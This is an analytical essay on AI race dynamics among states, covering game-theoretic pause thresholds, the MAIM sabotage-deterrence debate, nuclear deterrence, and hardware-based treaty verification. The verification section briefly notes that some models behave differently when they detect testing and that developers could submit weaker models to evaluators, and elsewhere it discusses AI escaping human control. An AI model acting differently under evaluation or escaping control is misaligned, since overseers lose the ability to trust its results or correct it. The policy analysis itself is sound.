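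Two states, a leader and a follower, each decide whether to race or pause. The model has five quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap, or how far the leader is ahead. It is 0 at parity.
- W is the winner's advantage. It runs from 0, when losing costs nothing, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. It can be greater than 1, and both states pay it whoever is to blame.
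- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is low, the more capable state almost always wins.
- s is the level of safety. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), and the follower with probability 1 − P. Racing against a state that has paused gives a boost B = (1 − s)/σ. If a state would win with probability P when both make the same choice, its chance rises to P/(P + (1 − P)exp(−B)) if it races alone and falls to P/(P + (1 − P)exp(B)) if it pauses alone. At parity, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 68% when σ is 0.2, and to 82% when σ is 0.1. This is the contest of Emery-Xu and colleagues with decisiveness equal to 1/σ, which is 5 and 10 in these two cases.

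A state's expected utility has two parts. If it wins, it gets 1 with probability s and pays C with probability 1 − s, using its own safety level. If it loses, it gets 1 − W with the probability that the rival's AI is safe, and pays C otherwise. In symbols, where r is the rival's safety level:

EU = Pr(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + Pr(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Setting the value of pausing equal to the value of racing gives four thresholds for C, one for each combination of state and rival's choice. Two abbreviations shorten them, a = W(1 − exp(−B))/(1 − s) and b = sW(exp(B) − 1)/(1 − s), where s is now the racing level of 0.85. In the table, W = 1.

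| A state pauses once C reaches | Formula | Parity, σ = 0.2 | Parity, σ = 0.1 | Gap of 0.2, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower pauses | a(1 − P) − 1 | 0.76 | 1.59 | −0.38 |
| Leader, if the follower races | b(1 − P) − 1 | 2.16 | 8.86 | 1.35 |
| Follower, if the leader pauses | aP − 1 | 0.76 | 1.59 | 3.56 |
| Follower, if the leader races | bP − 1 | 2.16 | 8.86 | 16.38 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the results into four "worlds". For two equal states with σ at 0.2, the world depends on C. If C is below about 0.8, each state races whatever the other does, which they call Preemption. Between about 0.8 and 2.2, each pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races. This is the trust dilemma, which they call Trust. Above 2.2, each pauses even if the other races, which they call Safe Harmony.

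When σ falls to 0.1, luck matters less and a shortcut is worth more, so Preemption lasts until C reaches about 1.6, and neither state will pause alone until C is about 8.9. Critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, object that a unilateral American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. In this model, that is a sound reason not to stop alone unless the catastrophe is very bad, but it doesn't rule out stopping together.

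In the fourth world, Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. This happens with a gap of 0.2, σ at 0.1 and C at 3. The leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both paused, so it has little reason to accept a 15% chance of catastrophe. The follower can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, and C isn't high enough to deter it.

The leader's restraint still cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% if both race to about 6%, because a catastrophe can now happen only if the follower wins. If C rises from 3 to 4, the follower stops too. The leader pauses at that level whatever the follower does, so the follower need not fear that the leader will race ahead. Two equal states with the same C and σ would be in the world of Trust and might race out of suspicion. A clear lead can therefore make a halt easier to reach if both sides take the danger seriously enough.

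In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related study of risky technology races, a follower's willingness to gamble also depends on hostility. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* suggests a bargain in which the follower abstains from one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can want to keep this bargain without anyone enforcing it, depending on how far apart they are in the race.

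*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. In its game, unsafe development brings a higher payoff in every round but adds to the risk of an accident at the end. If both players always choose safety, each can expect a payoff of 59. If neither ever does, each can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding an accident, so mutual caution is better once the maximum risk is above about 13%. But an accident in this game harms only the player who has it. Players might behave differently if their recklessness could also destroy everyone else.

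People may also be a better guide to such games than simulations. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that frontier language models used more extreme policies than people did in a game of this kind.

### How far to trust the thresholds

The exact numbers depend heavily on the assumed 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was often around 5%, and between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. The surveys make 15% a reasonable guess but don't establish it.

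The value of s sets both the risk of racing and the speed gained by it, so a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one. Greater danger therefore makes it easier for states to pause together but harder for one to pause alone. At parity with σ at 0.2, raising the risk from 5% to 30% lowers the threshold for pausing together from about 1.2 to 0.3 and raises the threshold for pausing alone from about 1.7 to 3.1. Pausing alone would not become harder if the extra danger came from the technology itself and cutting corners saved no additional time.

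A smaller prize also lowers the thresholds. At parity, with σ at 0.1, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. A country that could convincingly promise to share the benefits of winning would give its rival less reason to race.

Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision, whereas a real pause would have to hold year after year. They expect a pause to make sense only until the safety gained by waiting longer is worth less than the chance to get ahead. They also leave out the option of continuing with more attention to safety, which many governments would probably prefer to either extreme. They treat each state as one person, but an American president, who faces an election every four years, may care more about the next election than about a risk decades away. If the results of Armstrong and colleagues apply here, having more countries in the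 race could make restraint even harder.

Perceptions are a bigger problem, because governments respond to the danger they believe in. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. These are good evidence that experts and some governments were concerned in 2023 and 2024, but we can infer little from them about a president who dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax in September 2026. In the model, he has in effect replaced the 15% risk with zero, so he would not stop at any value of C.

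The two states may also disagree about the danger. If China believed in it and the United States didn't, American leaders might race against a rival that wanted to stop. The model can't represent this because it gives both states the same C.

### What changes if nobody builds it

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them wins even when both pause, and σ affects only which one. The equations contain no outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence, although Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether it is possible. "Pausing" in the model is therefore closer to developing superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety. Under a real moratorium, neither state would get the prize, and a state that broke the agreement would have no competitor.

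*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a race between two sides in which the winner may lose control of its AI. If neither side builds, both get 0. Winning with an AI that stays under control is worth G, losing to one is worth −G, and loss of control is worth −D to both sides. If the winner loses control with probability p, building alone is worth (1 − p)G − pD on average. When p is greater than G/(G + D), this value is below 0 and mutual restraint is stable.

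The essay partly answers Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence couldn't prevent an AI race unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". That is true only if catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as victory is good, a state gains by stopping once the probability of doom exceeds 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be far worse than winning would be good should therefore find a moratorium worth keeping at quite a low risk, provided the other side keeps it too.

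A real halt is harder to sustain than the pause that Roussel and colleagues model, because a state that breaks a real moratorium is certain to win the race, not just more likely to. On their scale, with a 15% risk and the present situation worth half as much as a safe win, mutual restraint in the essay's game becomes stable only when C reaches about 2.3. In their own examples, the threshold for equal states is 0.8 or 1.6.

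The essay also points out that fear of losing can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. That fear gives a state a reason to build only if its rival builds, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the state would build even if its rival didn't. I think this is the essay's most useful contribution, because warnings about Chinese supremacy often appear in arguments that no agreement could work.

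But fear of losing does affect how much a state needs to trust its rival. Suppose that catastrophe is 9 times as bad as victory is good. If the risk of catastrophe is exactly 10%, restraint makes sense only if a state is certain that its rival will hold back. At 15%, it needs to be about 63% sure. If it also thinks that losing would be twice as bad as winning would be good, it needs to be about 72% sure. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more. On these numbers, that could make an agreement possible, but each state might need to be almost certain that the other would hold back.

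A reader of the essay raised a different difficulty, which is that superintelligence might let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks this way could gain far more from winning than his country would, and might race even when the country would do better to stop.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because "breakout" would be too easy. Even a state that preferred mutual restraint would hesitate to rely on an agreement if its rival could restart development and reach superintelligence undetected. His objection is strongest against an agreement that neither side can check.

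## Could the threat of sabotage keep the race stable?

Two states that can't verify an agreement might still hold back if each expects the other to sabotage any serious attempt to build superintelligence. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) proposed a strategy based on that expectation. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their wider plan also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with rivals, but most of the debate has been about MAIM.

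*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning and answers the critics. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Promises of good behaviour wouldn't reassure its rivals. Russia, for instance, wouldn't believe an American promise to use superintelligence only for peace.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that advantage to come from an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion. People would supervise very little of this research, so the developer might also lose control. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong.

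A government that saw such a project coming would already be spying on its rival's laboratories, and it would respond in steps. It could secretly spoil the training of a model, then launch open cyberattacks, then strike data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down before the next. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is credible because the most advanced AI depends on fragile chip supplies and on data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and because most laboratories had lax security in 2025.

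Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose ways to stop sabotage from turning into war. Governments would tell each other which projects they found intolerable, and would allow some inspection so that nobody attacked a data centre only running a chatbot. Developers would build large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also avoid fortifying the sites heavily, because a rival could take that as preparation for a bid for dominance.

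Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it isn't clear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. A defender of MAIM replied that it is both, though he or she admitted that the original proposal could have been clearer. On this defender's account, AI projects are vulnerable now, and governments should keep them that way.

### The nuclear comparison

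Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting advanced AI development, gives a similar checklist for deterrence of any kind in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Five conditions matter most for sabotage.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A visible red line | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, which may arrive by degrees |
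| Reliable detection | Defenders can see missiles coming | Governments rely mainly on espionage |
| A threat that works | Retaliation would almost certainly get through | Sabotage may only cause a delay |
| A threat that others believe | Enough weapons survive a first strike to answer it | The saboteur risks retaliation, perhaps nuclear |
| A reward for restraint | A state that doesn't attack keeps what it has | A state that stops loses its project anyway |

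Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised the problem in the last row in a RAND essay criticising MAIM. They argue that a state that gives up its bid for superintelligence loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments should tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all recursion, so that a state using safer methods could keep its AI industry. This is a good answer as long as the state believes its rival is also using safer methods.

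Hendrycks and Khoja also object to comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Sabotage can therefore deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They are right about that, but they also want early sabotage to signal that a state has crossed a line, and an anonymous attack does this poorly because the victim may not know whose line it crossed. MIRI's checklist doesn't depend on the nuclear comparison, because any deterrent threat needs a line that the threatening side can monitor and a response that the other side finds credible.

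Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* mainly objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it depends on each side remaining able to attack first. A hidden missile submarine made nuclear war less likely, but under MAIM a hidden data centre is a reason for alarm. Cold War logic and MAIM therefore lead to opposite advice about protecting data centres.

### Seeing the danger in time

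Each government would need to know roughly how close the other was to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either could. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had built for far less than leading American models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them.

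Research is also spread across at least a dozen American laboratories, as well as European ones such as Mistral, and a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can confirm it. Closer spying might make matters worse. An agent who finds out how far a laboratory has got may also steal its methods, and the government he is spying on can't be sure which he came for. That government also has a reason to plant false information that makes its progress look slower.

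Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a sprint to superintelligence, or might miss a new design that was the start of one. A government that thinks a missed warning would mean permanent subjection will be inclined to attack on weak evidence. Its rival knows this and so has a reason to attack even earlier.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM at least adds talks and inspections. Intelligence agencies would watch foreign laboratories even without MAIM, but a public promise of sabotage may make a government feel obliged to act on ambiguous evidence to keep its credibility. A government that had made no such promise could wait for better information.

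MIRI argues that the plan for inspections is circular. The threat of sabotage is meant to persuade a rival to admit inspectors, but a government can't threaten to sabotage a project it can't see. It would have to threaten something else to get inspectors in, and states usually resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think that governments could start with espionage and move on to inspection as they saw the benefits. This is plausible if espionage is good enough for the first stage, but Arnold doubts that it is.

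### Delay or defeat

Even successful sabotage might achieve little. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version of the model if something goes wrong. A state can rebuild a damaged data centre or move the work elsewhere. MIRI says even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Missiles wouldn't necessarily do better. Mazarr says each country has hundreds of AI-related targets and that neither could hit the other's without using nuclear weapons.

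Tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments, provide a little evidence. In two of them, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides have commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both have kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI's analyst had not yet come across a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development. He admits the sample is limited, and players who know nobody will really die may be more willing than governments to continue.

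Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. The threat forces an aggressive state to spend time and money on protection instead of research. If the state endures several rounds of sabotage and still refuses to negotiate, other states learn what it intends. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect a state that foresees this response to go on at all costs.

How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. A three-month delay to the United States would halve that lead, and a year's delay would reverse it. If both sides did equal damage, the lead would stay the same, but everyone would have more time.

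China might also have the easier option of stealing an American model. Wildeford and Delaney think it could very likely do this if it wanted to, and they treat this as a reason to doubt that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the world. The defender of MAIM who replied to them counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft is less provocative than a missile strike, but it would leave two states with a dangerous system instead of one, which doesn't help if the main worry is loss of control.

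An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence must fail because the prize is so large that states will race despite a high risk of ruin. But the size of the prize wouldn't matter to a government that was certain of losing its project to sabotage. MAIM's weakness is that no government could be certain of this, and a large prize makes even a small chance of success worth pursuing.

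### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to treat recursion, in which AIs design the next generation of AIs, as intolerable. If a huge fleet of AIs were doing this without human help, they say, sabotage would clearly be justified. But a company can approach this point gradually, by letting AI write more of the code, then run the experiments, then choose which experiments to run. MIRI compares this to salami slicing, in which an aggressor takes so little at a time that no single slice seems worth fighting over. A company can also get there without trying, since a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research.

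MIRI also thinks that the line comes too late, because recursion might move too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute a version of this argument to David Abecassis, who gives a timescale of days or weeks. They answer that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections could help governments enforce earlier limits if recursion proved too fast. To decide whether it could safely wait, a government would have to judge which estimate was right before anyone had seen recursion happen.

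They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Courts also apply imprecise standards, such as "reasonable". But recursion may be harder to detect than the acts the United States already tries to deter. Washington is vague about how it would respond to an attack on the grid or an invasion of Taiwan, but everyone would know if either had happened, whereas rivals may not know whether recursion has.

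MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. A government can monitor these more easily than the daily work of AI researchers. But this would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

An earlier idea was to use the threat of force to enforce a rule that states had agreed on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, suggested something like this in *Time* in 2023, writing that the members of an international moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, makes the legal point more carefully in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by RAND. He argues that a coalition that threatens force against a state for breaking well-defined safety standards is in a different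 position from a state that attacks because no standards exist. A state threatened by the coalition would also know exactly how to avoid an attack.

### From sabotage to war

The most serious objection is that an attack could escalate. The first Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders would have to weigh that before sabotaging an American project, and Wildeford and Delaney suggest they might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Their threat would then be a bluff, and American leaders might call it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both governments believe the threats, each studies the other's laboratories with near paranoia, and a misreading could start a war.

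Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the temptation to attack comes from the race. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' projects, and an agreed escalation ladder would give it milder options. They also regard sabotage as self-defence, because the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor. But American leaders might think they were building superintelligence to protect themselves from China, and would then see Chinese sabotage as an unprovoked attack and respond accordingly.

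Most people now regard training a large model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do. Mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They cite the American effort against Iran's nuclear programme as an example of a state acting before it is too late. It shows that a powerful state will use force to stop a rival from acquiring a dangerous technology, but Iran, unlike China and Russia, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

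*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. The newsletter Import AI summarises the paper's answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. It notes that this puts government advisers in a difficult position, because explaining how much AI could change may make an attack more likely, but keeping leaders uninformed seems irresponsible. This is especially a problem for MAIM, because sabotage can't deter leaders unless they take superintelligence seriously, and leaders who do are also the most likely to start a preventive war.

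### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Much of the fear behind MAIM rests on the idea that superintelligence could make nuclear weapons useless. In his essay for the RAND collection, James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat any such attempt. He begins with how nuclear weapons changed war. A state no longer has to defeat an enemy's army before it can destroy the enemy's cities. The stronger side usually won wars between great powers before nuclear weapons. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, and the side that cares more can win.

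North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny. It can still deter an American invasion, and it has not disarmed even though the United States has thousands more warheads. A country made very rich by AI would have the same difficulty invading or disarming a nuclear-armed rival.

To escape this situation, a state would have to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one the enemy fired. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform correctly on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse this under real conditions. Better computers don't remove the problem, because an AI would have no data to estimate the chance of success from.

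The defender can add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep them in Lake Baikal. A general can even choose his plan by tossing a coin in private, and no intelligence, however great, could predict the result without information about the toss. Missile defence is even harder, since new missiles can change course unpredictably and a state can find other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences.

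Poseidon is Fearon's best evidence, because it is a countermeasure that a state began preparing before anyone had a defence good enough to require it. His argument is weakest on timing. He grants that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's nuclear forces, and that the scramble to restore deterrence might be dangerous. An attacker would also need time to build what its AI had designed. But as Mueller warns in the same collection, a state that feared a disarming strike might still attack to prevent it, even if the strike was never possible.

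If Fearon is right, a nuclear power has much less reason to sabotage a rival's data centres, because its weapons already protect it from conquest. But those weapons don't protect it from a rival's AI that has escaped human control, so fear of that could still justify sabotage. Fearon says he has no considered view on this danger. Countries without nuclear weapons have more reason to fear conquest, but most have less power to stop a superpower's project.

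### Could speed make the race safer?

In an essay in the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period comes before AGI, while governments are guessing at each other's progress and intentions. She argues that moving through this period quickly could make war less likely. She compares the period before AGI to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

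She also expects AGI to help. A government could use it to model how a blockade or sanctions would look to an adversary, and where the adversary might escalate. Rival states could run separate systems but agree on common assumptions and formats, so that they could compare forecasts. Leaders who disagreed on other matters might then agree on what would happen if one of them made a particular move.

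Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability, and she admits that a state which reveals these things may lose out to one that hides them. A race tends to encourage hiding. Her historical comparison also poses a problem for her argument, because the crises she mentions came after the bomb had arrived. Both superpowers had tested nuclear weapons by 1949, and they came close to war over Cuba thirteen years later. They had lacked time to build secure forces and learn how the other side would behave, and faster development of AI would leave less time for both.

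Brundage argues the opposite in his essay. He says outside testers used to have many months with some new models, but by 2025 they often had only days or weeks, partly because of competition. He expects the speed and complexity of change to make international crises likely. He and Kreps may disagree less than it seems, because Kreps wants speed combined with transparency, and Brundage wants shared standards that rivals can check. Speed without either would bring AGI sooner but leave governments just as uncertain about each other.

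### Riding out the race

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND in April 2026, takes another approach. It proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster however the race develops, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI. Like nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, the strategy would leave an enemy with less to gain by attacking.

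Mazarr has a similar plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Because promises alone wouldn't be enough, the United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind, and disperse and protect its AI facilities. It would prepare its hospitals, power stations and other essential services for AI-assisted attacks by terrorists or criminals, which Mazarr considers a more likely danger than sudden conquest. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that preparing also has a competitive benefit, because if AI accidents become a normal part of using the technology, even a small advantage in coping with them could grow over time into a decisive one.

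Resilience has a clear advantage over MAIM because it doesn't require a government to recognise the exact moment when a rival becomes dangerous. It also gives a victim more choices, because a state that expects to recover from an attack doesn't have to retaliate within hours, before it knows who was responsible.

But Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with new discoveries taking years to reach factories and armies. If AI began to improve itself as quickly as Hendrycks fears, protecting American data centres would not slow a Chinese project. Nor would it help if the Chinese developer lost control of its AI, and China's own protections would make the project harder for others to shut down.

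Protecting AI projects can also look threatening. If a state fortified its projects and refused inspection, Hendrycks and Khoja would conclude that it was probably preparing a bid for dominance, even if it had only followed RAND's advice. Inspections and promises not to attack might ease that suspicion, but Mazarr also wants to hide some AI facilities, which would make them harder for rivals to sabotage and for inspectors to check.

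## Could rival states agree on limits and check each other?

A treaty limiting AI would do little for a government that couldn't tell whether its rival was complying. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned germ weapons but provided for no inspections, and secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, is therefore a large part of the problem. Some methods already exist, such as site visits and satellite photographs, but those that would most reassure a suspicious rival are still being researched.

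### What there is to limit

An agreement could limit how much computing power a country has, how large a model it trains, what its models can do, or what it uses them for.

| Limit on | What a rival would check | Methods that exist | Methods still in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | How many AI chips there are, and where | Sales records, satellites, site visits, espionage | Secure tracking of every chip from the factory onwards |
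| Training runs | What the chips have computed | Electricity use, company logs, interviews with staff | Hardware that can prove what it computed |
| Capabilities | What finished models can do | Tests by outside experts | Tests that neither a model nor its developer can fool |
| Uses | Whether, say, a person approves each air strike | Declarations, espionage | Checks on the software inside weapons |

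Computing power is the easiest thing to check because the hardware takes up space. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Only a few factories can make these chips. Each side would declare how many chips it had and where. Inspectors would compare these declarations with factory and sales records, then visit the sites and check serial numbers, while intelligence agencies looked for undeclared sites.

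Experience with export controls suggests a count of chips would be rough. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but some still get through. In December 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia told Congress, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Alibaba says it is training the next version of its Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Inspectors couldn't count these Chinese chips from Nvidia's sales records, so the more China relies on them, the more a count depends on access to Chinese factories.

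Inspectors can't tell from counting the chips in a data centre whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a company could forge its logs. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and they would repeat a few parts of the run, chosen at random, to check whether the fingerprints matched. This works only if the owner can't tamper with the chips.

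A limit on capabilities addresses the danger most directly, since two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. But a developer could submit a weaker model than its best for testing, and some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Such a limit also takes effect late, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

Limits on use are the hardest to check. A drone that waits for a human order may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could change the software after the inspectors leave.

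### What worked for missiles

Nuclear inspectors could measure physical things. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. It showed inspectors the one thing they needed to know, whether a missile was an SS-20, with little disruption to the missile base.

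Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, see nothing comparable for AI. The nearest candidate is interpretability research, which examines a neural network's internal workings to find out what it is doing, but its results aren't yet conclusive enough for experts to generally accept them. Fujimoto and Benz also cite two difficulties that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out in 2023: small laboratories can advance AI, and the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The first difficulty applies poorly to today's largest models, which need enormous data centres, but it could become more important as methods improve.

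Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for limits on military AI. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk by making each side's activities more visible without limiting them. Even the nuclear precedent has weakened, because New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Building the check into the chip

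The most ambitious proposal for checking training runs is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, work out how hostile states might use one. It would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a secure enclosure with a second chip, called the guarantee processor. If anyone tries to break in, the device disables itself.
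2. The AI chip's data passes through the guarantee processor, which compares the work with an agreed rule, such as a maximum size for training runs.
3. The guarantee processor produces a signed statement that the work kept to the rule. The other country can check the signature without seeing the model or its training data.
4. Under a stricter agreement, the guarantee processor blocks forbidden work instead of only reporting on it, or stops the chip when its operating licence runs out.

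Each country would then have to trust the device instead of its rival. Companies already sell security modules and tamper-resistant casings, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that these would withstand a hostile government. Chipmakers rush products out, and their customers aren't good at judging security. A government might also suspect a deliberate weakness in the design. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards.

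The rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If they can't work together, they could duplicate its security parts instead. Each bloc would supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different outputs. Each bloc could also supply its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Duplication might raise the cost of the security from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip, which a government could afford if it cared about the treaty.

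Each bloc could also make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a reason to make them hard to open. They couldn't safely make each other's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in the licensing system might let one bloc switch off the other's chips.

Even a perfect design is useless if the factory makes something else. Aarne and Petrie want cameras and representatives of each bloc in every factory, independent tests of every guarantee processor, and sealed packaging between sites. Inspectors would also pick about one in a thousand finished devices at random and examine them much more closely. If a cheat slips n bad devices into production, the chance that at least one is in this sample is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 0.1% for one bad device, 63% for 1,000, and 95% for 3,000.

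Sampling is therefore a good defence against a state that wants thousands of compromised chips for a secret training run, as long as inspectors can recognise a compromised chip. Aarne and Petrie think a single compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system, so sampling does little to prevent theft. They also propose distributing devices to customers at random, so that nobody could arrange to buy the compromised ones.

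States would still have to deal with the AI chips that have no such device, including all those in use now. Aarne and Petrie would register chip factories, chips and large data centres, and probably exempt the graphics cards in home computers. National intelligence agencies would look for secret sites and report them to an international body, much as they do with nuclear programmes. American, British and French intelligence agencies found Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow, which the three governments exposed in 2009.

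Someone would also have to decide when the rules in the chips should change. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring the agreement of all the approving states, with a basic set of rules to fall back on if they can't agree. Each state's veto protects it from rivals who might use an update to cripple its industry, but also makes it easy for one state to keep an outdated rule in force.

They think a basic version of the system could grow fairly quickly, but that very high assurance would take longer. The electronics are more promising, because engineers can often check a chip's logic mathematically. The enclosure is more doubtful, because physical security is a less developed science than cryptography, and the enclosure must withstand a government that has the chip in its own building and years to work on it.

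### Enough openness, but not too much

Inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival may also reveal enough to help it steal technology or attack the site. In the 1990s American intelligence used the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. An inspector at an AI data centre could learn how a company trains its models and where the power lines and cooling plant are. A state that expects its rivals to sabotage its projects would, by admitting inspectors, give them information they need to do it.

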